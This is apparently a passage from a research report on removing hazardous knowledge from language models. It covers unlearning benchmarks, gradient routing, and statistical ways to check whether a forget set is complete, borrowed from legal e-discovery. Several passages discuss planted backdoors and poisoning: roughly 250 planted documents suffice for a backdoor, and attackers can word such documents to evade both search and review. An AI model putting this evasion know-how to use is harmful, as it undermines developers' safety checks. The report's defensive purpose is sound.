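In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearned WMDP's hazardous topics from Zephyr-7B using either the full forget set or a random part of it. They used RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations on forget documents towards random values, and NPO, which trains the model to give those documents a lower probability than it originally did. The table shows the percentage of WMDP questions the model answered correctly after unlearning, where guessing would score 25%.

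| Forget set used | Biology, RMU | Biology, NPO | Cybersecurity, RMU | Cybersecurity, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| All of it | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 31.8 |
| Random 10% | 27.6 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| Random 5% | 28.0 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 32.8 |

Pal and colleagues found that unlearning with 5 per cent of the documents worked about as well as using all of them, with similar effects on general knowledge. They call this a coreset effect, after the term for a small subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. Choosing the subset more carefully barely improved on random selection. Small subsets need more training, though. RMU normally goes through the forget set once, but with 1 per cent of the documents it needed more than 70 passes.

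Gaps within the documents don't seem to matter much either. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked random tokens in every forget document. RMU cut the biology score from 63.9 to 32.3 per cent with intact documents and to 33.8 per cent with 30 per cent of the tokens masked. Heavier masking made unlearning noticeably worse. On a second benchmark, which tests whether a model can forget the Harry Potter books, NPO reduced a measure of word-for-word recall from 99.8 to almost zero with or without the masking. But 70 per cent of every document remained, so these results don't show whether unlearning works when whole documents are missing.

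Both teams think a small number of important words produces most of the unlearning. Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the keywords in their subsets, such as disease names, and found that unlearning on those words alone achieved most of the effect.

The keyword result suggests that models unlearned on a small subset of the forget set may be reacting to vocabulary rather than losing the knowledge. Given the start of a passage from the forget set, the unlearned models produced gibberish. A model that had learned to do this whenever certain biological terms appeared could still have the knowledge. Recovery experiments such as Deeb and Roger's (2024) have shown that a little fine-tuning often brings such knowledge back. Pal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news articles restored some of the lost knowledge. In some cases, it restored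 more in models that had unlearned from a small subset than in those that had used the full forget set.

### Facts left off the request

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, got a much less encouraging result with TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They chose 15 facts about each of 20 authors and taught LLaMA-2-7B-Chat ten of each author's 15, along with everything about the other 180 authors. They then used gradient ascent to make the model forget five of the ten facts it had learned about each of the 20, leaving the other five out of the forget set. In a second version, the forget set also included the five facts that the model had never learned.

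The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answer, before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Facts | Before | Incomplete request | Request with never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

After the incomplete request, the model had forgotten the omitted facts only slightly more than facts about unrelated authors. It had got worse at everything, and there was little sign that forgetting one fact about an author had made it forget other facts about the same author. Adding facts the model had never learned barely improved the intended forgetting but did a lot of extra damage elsewhere.

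A short calculation helps explain both results. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_D$ the gradient on some other set of facts $D$. One step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on $D$ by about

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\, g_F \cdot g_D$$

This closely resembles the influence formula without its curvature correction. Forgetting spreads to $D$ only if the two gradients point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues found that the gradient for the requested facts aligned about as well with unrelated authors as with omitted facts about the same authors. The gradient for never-learned facts aligned far more strongly with the facts the model was supposed to keep. Because the model had no specific memory of the never-learned facts to erase, the update mostly damaged its general knowledge.

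Low precision can therefore damage the model even when the extra items on a list look harmless. Kim and colleagues also compared three automatically generated forget sets in which 54, 68 and 91 per cent of the facts were ones the model had never been taught. Unlearning these sets raised the loss on facts the model should have kept by 0.11, 0.31 and 3.53 respectively.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

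The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of forget set differ in how much their contents overlap. Papers about pathogens share vocabulary and much background, so an update that disrupts one will probably disrupt many. An invented author's birthplace, however, is unrelated to the titles of her books. Pal and colleagues suspect the same, and expect that the coreset effect would be considerably smaller if the forget documents were independent of one another.

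The contents of a forget set matter as well as its size. In the Harry Potter experiments with DUMIC, Wang and colleagues compared two forget sets of 236 examples each. One covered only the target facts, and the other also covered supporting facts from which a model could infer them. With all five unlearning methods, the second set did more to break the chains of inference, raising the score by 0.03 to 0.17. It also did more damage to nearby facts.

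The tests also differ. Kim and colleagues could distinguish targeted forgetting from general decline by comparing the omitted facts with unrelated ones. A drop in WMDP accuracy doesn't make that distinction for neighbouring subjects. In Li and colleagues' original test, RMU damaged knowledge of ordinary virology, which suggests that at least some of the spread follows the subject matter, whether or not the knowledge is hazardous.

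A practical skill probably falls between these cases. Unlearning from a few English repair manuals might well spread to other English repair manuals, which use the same words, but it's less likely to reach a table of sprocket sizes or a program that calculates gear ratios. Kim and colleagues tested only facts about people, and they note that procedural knowledge may need a different approach.

### When retraining is the wrong standard

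*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case in which a developer has found only some of the harmful training data but wants to remove the effect of all of it. In corrective unlearning, retraining without the identified examples is no longer the ideal result, because the rest of the harmful data would remain in the training set.

In one test, researchers planted a backdoor by adding a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, and giving them all the same wrong label. Retraining didn't help at all when the developer had found fewer than 80 per cent of the poisoned images. Even at 80 per cent, the remaining 100 images kept the backdoor working.

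Selective Synaptic Dampening did much better. It shrinks the weights that matter far more to the identified examples than to the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developer had found only 10 per cent of the poisoned images (50 of 500). But it also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 percentage points, from 90.5 per cent.

The same method failed completely in a second test, in which the researchers swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs. Goel and colleagues think this is because the backdoor depended on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. Their measurements support this. For the backdoor, a few weights were around 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the others, but for the swapped labels, no weight's ratio reached 200. A skill that a model learns from many kinds of document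 seems more likely to resemble the second case.

The identified images were also a random sample of the harmful ones. That's a reasonable assumption if a developer has carefully inspected a random part of the corpus, but a keyword search over-represents documents that use the keywords.

### Steering a subject into removable weights

If concentrated knowledge is easier to remove, a developer could try to concentrate it during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, reserve part of a network for an unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labelled with that subject, they block or reduce updates to selected weights outside the reserved part, so that most of the learning happens inside it. Unlabelled documents update the whole network as usual. After training, they delete the reserved part.

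Cloud and colleagues make the surprising claim that this also works on unlabelled documents, an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled documents first builds useful features in the reserved part of the model. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabelled documents. This leaves less error to correct, so training is less likely to build the same features in the ordinary weights.

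A toy example shows how unlearning could succeed with an incomplete forget set. Suppose a model's answer for the gear hub's setting is $a+b$, where $a$ is an ordinary weight, $b$ is a reserved one, and both start at 0. Labelled manuals update only $b$, which rises to 4.2. If the model then trains on an unlabelled manual, its answer is already right, so $a$ stays at 0, and deleting $b$ removes the setting. But if the unlabelled manual had come first, both weights would have risen to 2.1, and deleting $b$ would have left half the answer.

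In their main language test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to make it unlearn the fifth that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. It also worsened performance on the other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it got. An alternative design that activated the reserved part of the model only on labelled stories failed whenever labels were missing. This fits the explanation, since a part that is switched off can't absorb anything.

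*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Labelled documents can't update the ordinary weights at all, and the model is also trained on some text known to be harmless with the reserved weights switched off. The researchers trained a 64-million-weight model on English and Spanish stories, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish.

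Leakage is the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as the tested model, expressed as a percentage of the unlabelled Spanish the tested model trained on. With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100 per cent by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

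Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using the site's own topic classifier to label the articles. Their method removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles did, even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Restoring the lost biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as with the stricter filter. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. Their method used about 5 or 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general performance.

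*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tested a related method on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With only half the training data labelled, a model with 800 million weights did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Part of that 60 per cent reflects general command of language, which any text can teach. In a separate experiment on children's stories with every label present, even a filtered model scored 65 per cent on one of the removed topics.

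There is some direct evidence for absorption. Shilov and colleagues showed their trained model new Spanish text with the masking turned off, and found that the gradients fell mainly on the reserved weights. However, they had trained that model with perfect labels. Roland and colleagues say they haven't directly tested whether absorption explains their own result.

A bigger uncertainty is which labels are missing. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled text closely resembled the unlabelled text. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) contrasts this with its own setup, which uses monitors with systematic blind spots. A developer's search has blind spots too, such as material in other languages.

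One encouraging result comes from Cloud and colleagues, who trained a model with 700 million weights and routed the updates from just 20 virology-related tokens, including "virus" and "RNA", to a reserved part of it. After they deleted that part and briefly retrained the model, its loss was 0.171 higher than before on WMDP's biology text, excluding those 20 tokens, and only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. The effect extended beyond the labeled tokens to closely related text in the same language. It's unclear whether weights trained on English repair manuals would also capture what the model learns from a German wall chart.

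### Outside the guarantee

A developer could reasonably use any of these methods as a practical safeguard, but a deletion guarantee wouldn't cover forgetting beyond the listed documents. As in the puncture example, a certified algorithm has to match a model that still learns from the unlisted documents, so a method that generalises better from a sample does worse by that standard.

The same is true of gradient routing. If a developer removed the labelled documents from the corpus and retrained, knowledge of the subject would not build up in the reserved weights, and the model would learn it from the unlabelled documents in the ordinary way. The developer would have to test the finished model for any assurance that knowledge from the unlabelled documents is gone.

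## How could completeness be measured?

A developer relying on a deletion guarantee needs to know how many documents the search for the forget set missed. Planted documents give an exact figure for recall, but only for the planted documents. Lawyers have worked for decades on the more general problem of estimating what a search missed. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a company may have to search a huge archive and then defend the search to an opponent who suspects it missed something.

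The lawyers' best method is to read a random sample of the documents that the search discarded, which can put an upper limit on how many responsible documents it missed. The limit is loose for a web-sized corpus, and it holds only if the person reading the sample can recognise a responsible document.

### What two lawyers thought they had found

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) studied the defence team in a large corporate lawsuit. The team had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in an IBM text-search system. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The paralegals kept refining each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 per cent of the relevant documents.

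The researchers then took random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers graded these without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests used for the results, the searches had found an average of 20 per cent of the relevant documents. That figure is a maximum, because the researchers didn't sample the rest of the collection.

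Precision averaged 79 per cent, so most of what the lawyers read was relevant, and they never saw what the searches had missed. This probably helps explain their confidence. The searches failed mainly because nobody could predict the documents' wording. Critics of an accident used the word "accident", while people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation". Some documents relevant to a request about steel quantities gave only the number of girders and beams. One device had five different names, and the researchers stopped looking for more only because they ran out of time.

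A modern classifier doesn't need to match exact words, so 20 per cent is a poor guide to what a developer would achieve today. But a developer could still easily make the lawyers' mistake. Reading part of a forget set and finding nearly all of it relevant measures precision, not recall.

### Technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier trained on those labels scores every unread document. The lawyers read the highest-scoring batch, the classifier retrains on their decisions, and the cycle repeats. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, distinguish reviews that continue like this to the end from those in which the team stops training and uses the final classifier to choose what else to read. A developer could search for a forget set in the same way, starting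 from a few known sources.

A common rule of thumb is to stop reviewing documents when new batches contain few relevant ones. This takes no extra reading, but the batches come from the top of the classifier's ranking, so they provide little evidence about relevant documents that the classifier consistently scores low.

A control sample avoids this problem. Reviewers read a random sample of the whole collection, separately from the search, and mark the relevant documents. The share of these that the search later finds is an estimate of its recall. Lewis and colleagues calculated how many of them the search must find to give 95 per cent confidence that its recall is at least 80 per cent.

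| Relevant documents in the control sample | Number the search must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

A search tested on 14 relevant documents must find them all to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its recall is above 80 per cent. If its recall were only 80 per cent, it would find all 14 with probability $0.8^{14}$, or about 4 per cent. At the same confidence, showing a recall above 99 per cent takes at least 299 relevant documents, even if the search finds them all.

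Collecting 299 relevant documents is hard when they are rare. If one document in a thousand is relevant, reviewers have to read about 299,000 to find them. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, gives this burden as one reason many reviewers now prefer an elusion test.

### Sampling the discard pile

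Elusion is the share of relevant documents in the discard pile, which contains everything the search left out. To estimate it, reviewers read a random sample of the pile. If a share $p$ of the pile is relevant, the chance that $n$ random documents include no relevant ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on $p$, with 95 per cent confidence, when the sample is clean:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

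Suppose a developer's discard pile has 1.26 billion documents, about as many as OLMo3-7B's whole corpus, and a sample of 3,000 contains nothing relevant. The limit on elusion is about 0.1 per cent, which sounds excellent. But 0.1 per cent of 1.26 billion is 1.26 million documents. If the search found 2 million relevant documents, its recall could be as low as

$$\frac{2}{2 + 1.26} \approx 61\%$$

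To show 99 per cent recall, the developer has to show that the search missed at most one document for every 99 it found. With 2 million found, that allows about 20,200 missed documents, or 0.0016 per cent of the pile. The table also gives the figures for a rarer subject, with 20,000 documents found.

| Relevant documents found | Recall shown by 3,000 clean documents | Clean documents needed to show 99% |
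|---|---|---|
| 2 million | At least 61% | About 187,000 |
| 20,000 | At least 1.6% | About 18.7 million |

An elusion figure means little without the number of relevant documents found. A single document can also change the figures sharply. If one of the 3,000 documents turned out to be relevant, the limit on missed documents would rise to about 2 million, and the recall shown for the larger subject would fall to 50 per cent.

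The calculation assumes that every document on the list is relevant. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give a formula for combining the two samples. If 360 of 400 documents sampled from the 2-million list are relevant, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that at least 87 per cent of the list, or about 1.74 million documents, is relevant. The recall the developer can demonstrate then falls from 61 to 58 per cent. Overall confidence falls to 90 per cent, because either limit could be wrong.

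### Why a sample can't certify 100 per cent

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that reading only the documents a search found can't put a useful limit on the number it missed. Two corpora could have identical found piles, even if the discard pile contains nothing relevant in one and only relevant documents in the other. A reviewer who reads only the found pile sees the same documents in both cases, so a limit that is safe for both must allow for the entire discard pile being relevant.

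They also prove a limit on how much reading a better sampling design can save. Suppose a test always passes a search that missed nothing, and passes an inadequate search at most 5 per cent of the time, wherever the missed documents are. To show 99 per cent recall in the 2-million example, any such test requires reading at least about 59,000 discarded documents on average when nothing is missing. Simple random sampling requires 187,000, so a better design could save at most about two thirds of the reading.

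The reading grows quickly as the permitted number of missed documents shrinks. For a pile of $N_0$ documents, a clean random sample rules out $m$ or more missed documents, with 95 per cent confidence, if its size is at least

$$n = N_0\left(1 - 0.05^{1/m}\right)$$

Ruling out even a single missed document means setting $m = 1$, which requires a sample of 95 per cent of the pile, or about 1.2 billion documents. Even then, a lone missed document has a 5 per cent chance of being in the unread part. A sample can therefore show, at a stated level of confidence, that a search missed fewer than some number of documents, but only reading the whole pile can show for certain that it missed none.

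### Testing until the search passes

If a search has missed 1.26 million documents, a sample of 3,000 will still contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time. If the developer fails the test, makes a minor change to the search and tries again with a new sample, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent. Lewis and colleagues describe a common version of this practice, in which the team adds each failed sample to the training data, continues the review, and tests again until a sample passes.

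Control samples have the same problem if a team keeps checking them and stops as soon as the estimate reaches its target. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a team aiming for 50 per cent recall has ten relevant documents in its control sample. It would stop on finding the fifth, but its recall would average only about 45 per cent.

*Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues, 2013) describes this bias. *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) explains that the estimate fluctuates around the true value during training, so a team that stops when it first reaches the target is more likely to stop on an overestimate. The paper recommends letting the team build the classifier by any method, then fixing the classifier and the sample size and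 running the official test once.

A team that fails can use the sample to improve its search, but it needs a new sample for the next test. It can also plan for several attempts. If it allows ten tests, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly passing an inadequate search, the total risk is at most 5 per cent. Each test then needs about 77 per cent more documents than a single test with a 5 per cent risk. A developer would have to commit to this plan before seeing any results, and an outsider would need some way to check that the developer ran no more than ten tests.

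### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture seems able to estimate the number of missed documents without anyone reading the discarded ones. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a keyword search finds 800 documents about gear hubs and an influence ranking finds 700, with 560 in common. The ranking found 560 of the keyword search's 800 documents, or 70 per cent. If it also found 70 per cent of all the relevant documents, the total is

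$$\frac{800 \times 700}{560} = 1{,}000$$

Together, the two searches found 940 different documents, so the estimate implies that they missed 60 and had a combined recall of 94 per cent.

The calculation works only if being found by one search doesn't make a document any more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, some documents are easy for both methods to find and others are hard for both, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the corpus also contained 1,000 German documents that neither search could find, the estimate would still be 1,000, but the true total would be 2,000 and combined recall would be 47 per cent.

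Two searches that specialise in different kinds of document can cause the opposite error. If one mostly finds manuals and the other mostly finds code, few documents will appear in both sets of results, and the estimate will be too high.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof applies here too, because nobody has read any document outside the two lists. Capture-recapture avoids that reading by assuming the two searches are independent, which the developer can't check from the lists alone. The method is more useful as a warning: if the two searches had only 100 documents in common, for example, the estimate would be 5,600, and the developer would have good reason to keep looking.

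### What courts accept

Courts don't require a party to find everything. Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits demands for evidence to what is proportional to the needs of the case, taking account of the amount at stake and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Lawyers who sign a response must have made a reasonable inquiry. A search can meet this standard even if everyone involved knows it missed some documents.

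Judges have applied the same standard to new technology. Practical Law (2016) identifies *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) as the first federal opinion to approve technology-assisted review. Grossman and Cormack, whose research helped persuade judges, report that courts in Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved it too.

Language models now do some of this work. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which a federal court in California decided on 30 June 2026, LinkedIn had used 25 keyword searches to narrow down its documents and planned to have a language model judge which of them to hand over. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, the model was to review 204,444 documents. It followed written criteria instead of learning from labelled examples, and people checked samples of its decisions.

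The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and error rates, among other things. Epiq's *AI and the Law* reports that the court refused to order LinkedIn to provide them. The court treated the language model like earlier review software. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the court required the plaintiffs to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced before they could see LinkedIn's test results.

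Other cases have gone further. Two days later, in *FTC v. Uber*, the same court ordered Uber to hand over a sample of documents marked irrelevant in its software's training set. DISCO, which sells review software, attributes the difference to the lack of a transparency agreement and a specific challenge to the tool's results. In *EEOC v. Tesla*, the two sides' protocol requires enough disclosure about search tools for the other side to negotiate knowledgeably. TransPerfect Legal's *EEOC v. Tesla, Inc* describes the approach as requiring statistical validation, including measures of recall and precision.

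The legal standard makes sense for a lawsuit, where both sides have other sources of evidence and a more thorough search might cost more than the dispute is worth. It would be a weak standard for a dangerous skill. If a regulator had to identify a specific missing document before seeing an elusion estimate, the regulator would first have to search the developer's corpus. An inadequate search could also cause far more harm than in most lawsuits, so proportionality itself would justify a much larger sample.

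### Can a reader recognise a responsible document?

A lawyer can usually tell by reading an email whether it is relevant, but reviewers disagree. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that a majority vote of three reviewers is more likely to match a further reviewer's decision than any single reviewer's judgement is. So measured recall depends partly on who judges relevance. But reviewers can at least discuss a disputed email and decide whether it bears on the case.

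A document may contribute to a skill without its text showing any sign of it. For example, customer-support conversations seem to help OLMo3-7B with social reasoning, and lists of numbers can pass on a preference for owls. Retraining without each sampled document, one at a time, would take far too many runs and would still miss documents that matter only in combination.

All the figures for the discard pile assume that the reader makes no mistakes. If the reader recognises only a tenth of the responsible documents, the upper limit on missed documents, based on a sample of 3,000 clean ones, rises from 1.26 million to 12.6 million, and the recall shown for the 2-million list falls from 61 to about 14 per cent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari can correct for such mistakes in some cases, but only if someone knows the minimum share of responsible documents that the reader catches. If the reader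 never recognises a certain kind of responsible document, a larger sample will not reveal it.

Having language models read the sample would be much cheaper, but it wouldn't solve this problem. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) reports that most respondents who priced both kinds of review put language models in a lower price band than lawyers. At a hypothetical price of one cent per document, reading 18.7 million documents would cost $187,000, and reading the entire discard pile would cost $12.6 million. A large developer could afford either. But if a model reads the whole pile, it becomes part of the search, and the documents it rejects form a new discard pile that someone else has to check.

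A developer could make a narrower claim that covers only documents that visibly state or demonstrate the skill. A competent reader can recognise these, so the developer could check a sample to estimate an upper limit on how many remain. That limit would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't cover documents that contribute to the skill in less visible ways.

### Missing whole kinds of document

A good overall figure can also hide a complete failure on one kind of document. *FOMO* (2021), a paper on legal searches, notes that a biased search could cover some topics thoroughly and miss others. Suppose 1 per cent of the discard pile is in German. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 German documents. Even if none of those 30 were relevant, as many as 9.5 per cent of the German documents, or about 1.2 million, could still be relevant.

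The developer could take a separate sample for each language and format. Sampling 3,000 documents from each of 20 groups would give a manageable total of 60,000. But the developer has to think of the right groups in advance and, for each one, find a reader who can recognise the skill in that language and format.

Some authors may also hide the content deliberately. The people who wrote about an "unfortunate situation" hid documents from the lawyers' search unintentionally, through their choice of words. An attacker who plants documents in a corpus could choose wording that misleads both the search and the reader.

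A random sample is unlikely to include any of a small number of planted documents, even if the reader checking it makes no mistakes. If the 250 or so documents behind Souly and colleagues' backdoor were in the discard pile, a random sample of 187,000 would have less than a 4 per cent chance of including one. To rule out 250 or more with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need a random sample of about 15 million documents, all of them clean.

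A safety test should therefore show that the search missed fewer documents than it takes to teach the skill, a number that can be found only by retraining. Recall is the wrong target because, even with 99 per cent recall, the list of 2 million documents would leave out about 20,200.

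## Do developers keep the records this needs?

A developer needs the corpus in the form the model trained on to retrain the model without certain documents, score documents for influence or sample a discard pile. A few open developers publish nearly all of their training corpora. Most commercial developers publish very little, so outsiders can't tell what they have kept. Neither European nor Californian law requires a record of individual documents.

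### What reconstruction requires

| Record | What a developer needs it for |
|---|---|
| Exact text after cleaning | Retraining, influence scores and checks on the discard pile |
| Duplicates and repeat counts | Finding every copy, and knowing how often the model trained on each |
| Order of documents and random seeds | Repeating one particular run, which methods like MAGIC analyse |
| Checkpoints, with the optimizer's state | Restarting partway through, or following influence through training |
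| Fine-tuning data | Finding sources added after pretraining |
| Teacher outputs, including any soft labels | Finding what came from another model |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks, scoring rules and attempts | Working out which rewards strengthened the skill |

The live web is a poor substitute for the cleaned text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built the Dolma3 corpus. The web portion began as 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, length and language reduced these to about 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion. Deduplication also removed repeated passages, such as headers and footers, from the remaining pages, which cut 14 per cent of the text. A page may therefore differ from its version in the corpus even if nobody has edited it since it was collected.

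Deduplication can also undo a deletion. The researchers kept the most recently crawled page from each group of near-identical pages. If a developer deleted that page and reran the process from the raw crawl, deduplication would keep the next most recent copy instead. The developer would have to delete the whole group or start from the cleaned corpus.

Repeat counts matter because the researchers trained on some high-quality pages up to seven times. If a model needs a certain number of exposures to learn a skill, a list of distinct documents doesn't show how close the remaining text comes to that number.

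Retraining without the deleted documents can start from the last checkpoint saved before the first of them appeared. If a forget set has 900 documents at random positions, the first one comes, on average, about 0.1 per cent of the way through the run, so for a widely documented skill, starting from a checkpoint would save almost no retraining.

Teacher outputs alone can fill a large archive. In the second stage of OLMo 3's training, about 58 per cent of the 100 billion tokens came from sources the researchers label synthetic, including reasoning written by Google's Gemini.

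### Why the model and the request aren't enough

A developer who discards the corpus may be unable to unlearn the forget set later. Radić and colleagues prove that unlearning with only the trained model and the forget set, which they call forget-only unlearning, can't always work, because training can discard information that a later deletion needs.

Suppose two shops each record the heights of riders who fit a large bicycle frame, and each shop's model is the smallest height on record. One shop has riders of 172, 175 and 190 cm, and the other has riders of 172, 185 and 190 cm, so both models are 172 cm. If the 172 cm rider asks for deletion, retraining gives 175 cm in the first shop and 185 cm in the second. A forget-only algorithm has the same model and the same request in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right.

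A little random noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each retrained model lands within 1 cm of its own answer 99 per cent of the time. With $\delta = 0$, the definition of certified unlearning allows the unlearned model to land outside the correct range with a probability of at most $0.01e^{\varepsilon}$. This must hold for both shops. The ranges around 175 and 185 don't overlap, so any output is outside at least one of them, and the two probabilities must add up to at least 1:

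$$0.01e^{\varepsilon} + 0.01e^{\varepsilon} \ge 1$$

So $e^{\varepsilon}$ is at least 50, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9. If the retrained models were accurate 99.9 per cent of the time, $e^{\varepsilon}$ would have to be at least 500. Radić and colleagues use a different measure of closeness, but the argument is the same.

They also calculate how much extra information a model would have to store. For a learner like the shop's, with 1,024 possible values for every record, the ordinary model holds about 10 bits of information about its data, but it would need about 1,000 bits to support almost exact deletion of up to 100 records. In another example, ordinary training sets all of a model's weights to zero whatever the data, yet supporting the deletion of even one record requires information that grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

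This doesn't prove that forget-only unlearning must fail on a language model. Large models memorise a lot of their training text, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning algorithm could use that memorised text. The result also doesn't apply to a developer who has kept the retain set or suitable summaries of it, which is a good reason to keep them.

Attribution depends on the corpus even more directly, because nobody can score a document they don't have. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested what an outsider could do without the trained model. A stand-in model trained on the same data gave similar scores, but only if it had the same type of architecture. The researchers did not test attribution without the data, which they say would undermine the task itself. Someone without the data is left with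 membership inference, which means taking a document they already have and trying to guess whether the model trained on it.

### An open corpus with a search engine

The OLMo 3 release is close to the best case. It includes the training mixes, the larger pools the researchers drew them from, intermediate checkpoints, training logs, code, and the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But Ettinger and colleagues describe the released mixes as reconstructions of what they sampled during training. The mixes include every document that contributed at least one token, so a document's presence doesn't mean the model trained on all of it.

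Few developers release the records needed to trace a capability to its training documents, and most "open" models are released only as downloadable weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

An open corpus also makes it possible to search everything a model trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data in about 4.5 seconds on average. The tool uses the search engine introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024).

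Infini-gram uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that starts there. All occurrences of "turn the barrel adjuster" are next to each other in this list, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary, so a search can find them in a few dozen steps instead of reading the whole corpus. OLMoTrace looks up the text starting at each position in the answer and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the stretches made of the rarest words, retrieves up to ten passages for each, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation.

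Once a developer has found a dangerous passage, infini-gram can locate every exact copy of it, which is very useful for one part of building a forget set. OLMoTrace itself would show only ten copies. But neither tool measures influence, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of a model's answer. They chose text matching partly because they considered influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens.

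Small changes in wording can defeat an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a rival method, because each new name broke the match into short fragments that many files share.

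### What closed developers disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Five questions covered the training data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it. The average score on these five was 15 per cent. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero, and only IBM scored full marks.

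IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. But an auditor still wouldn't get a record of every document's role in training from a developer with full marks, because the index asks only for the five largest sources each of public datasets, licensed data and synthetic data. Wan and colleagues narrowed the questions this way because companies had disclosed nothing in response to some broader ones. Souly and colleagues' backdoor needed only about 250 documents, too few to appear in a list of the largest sources.

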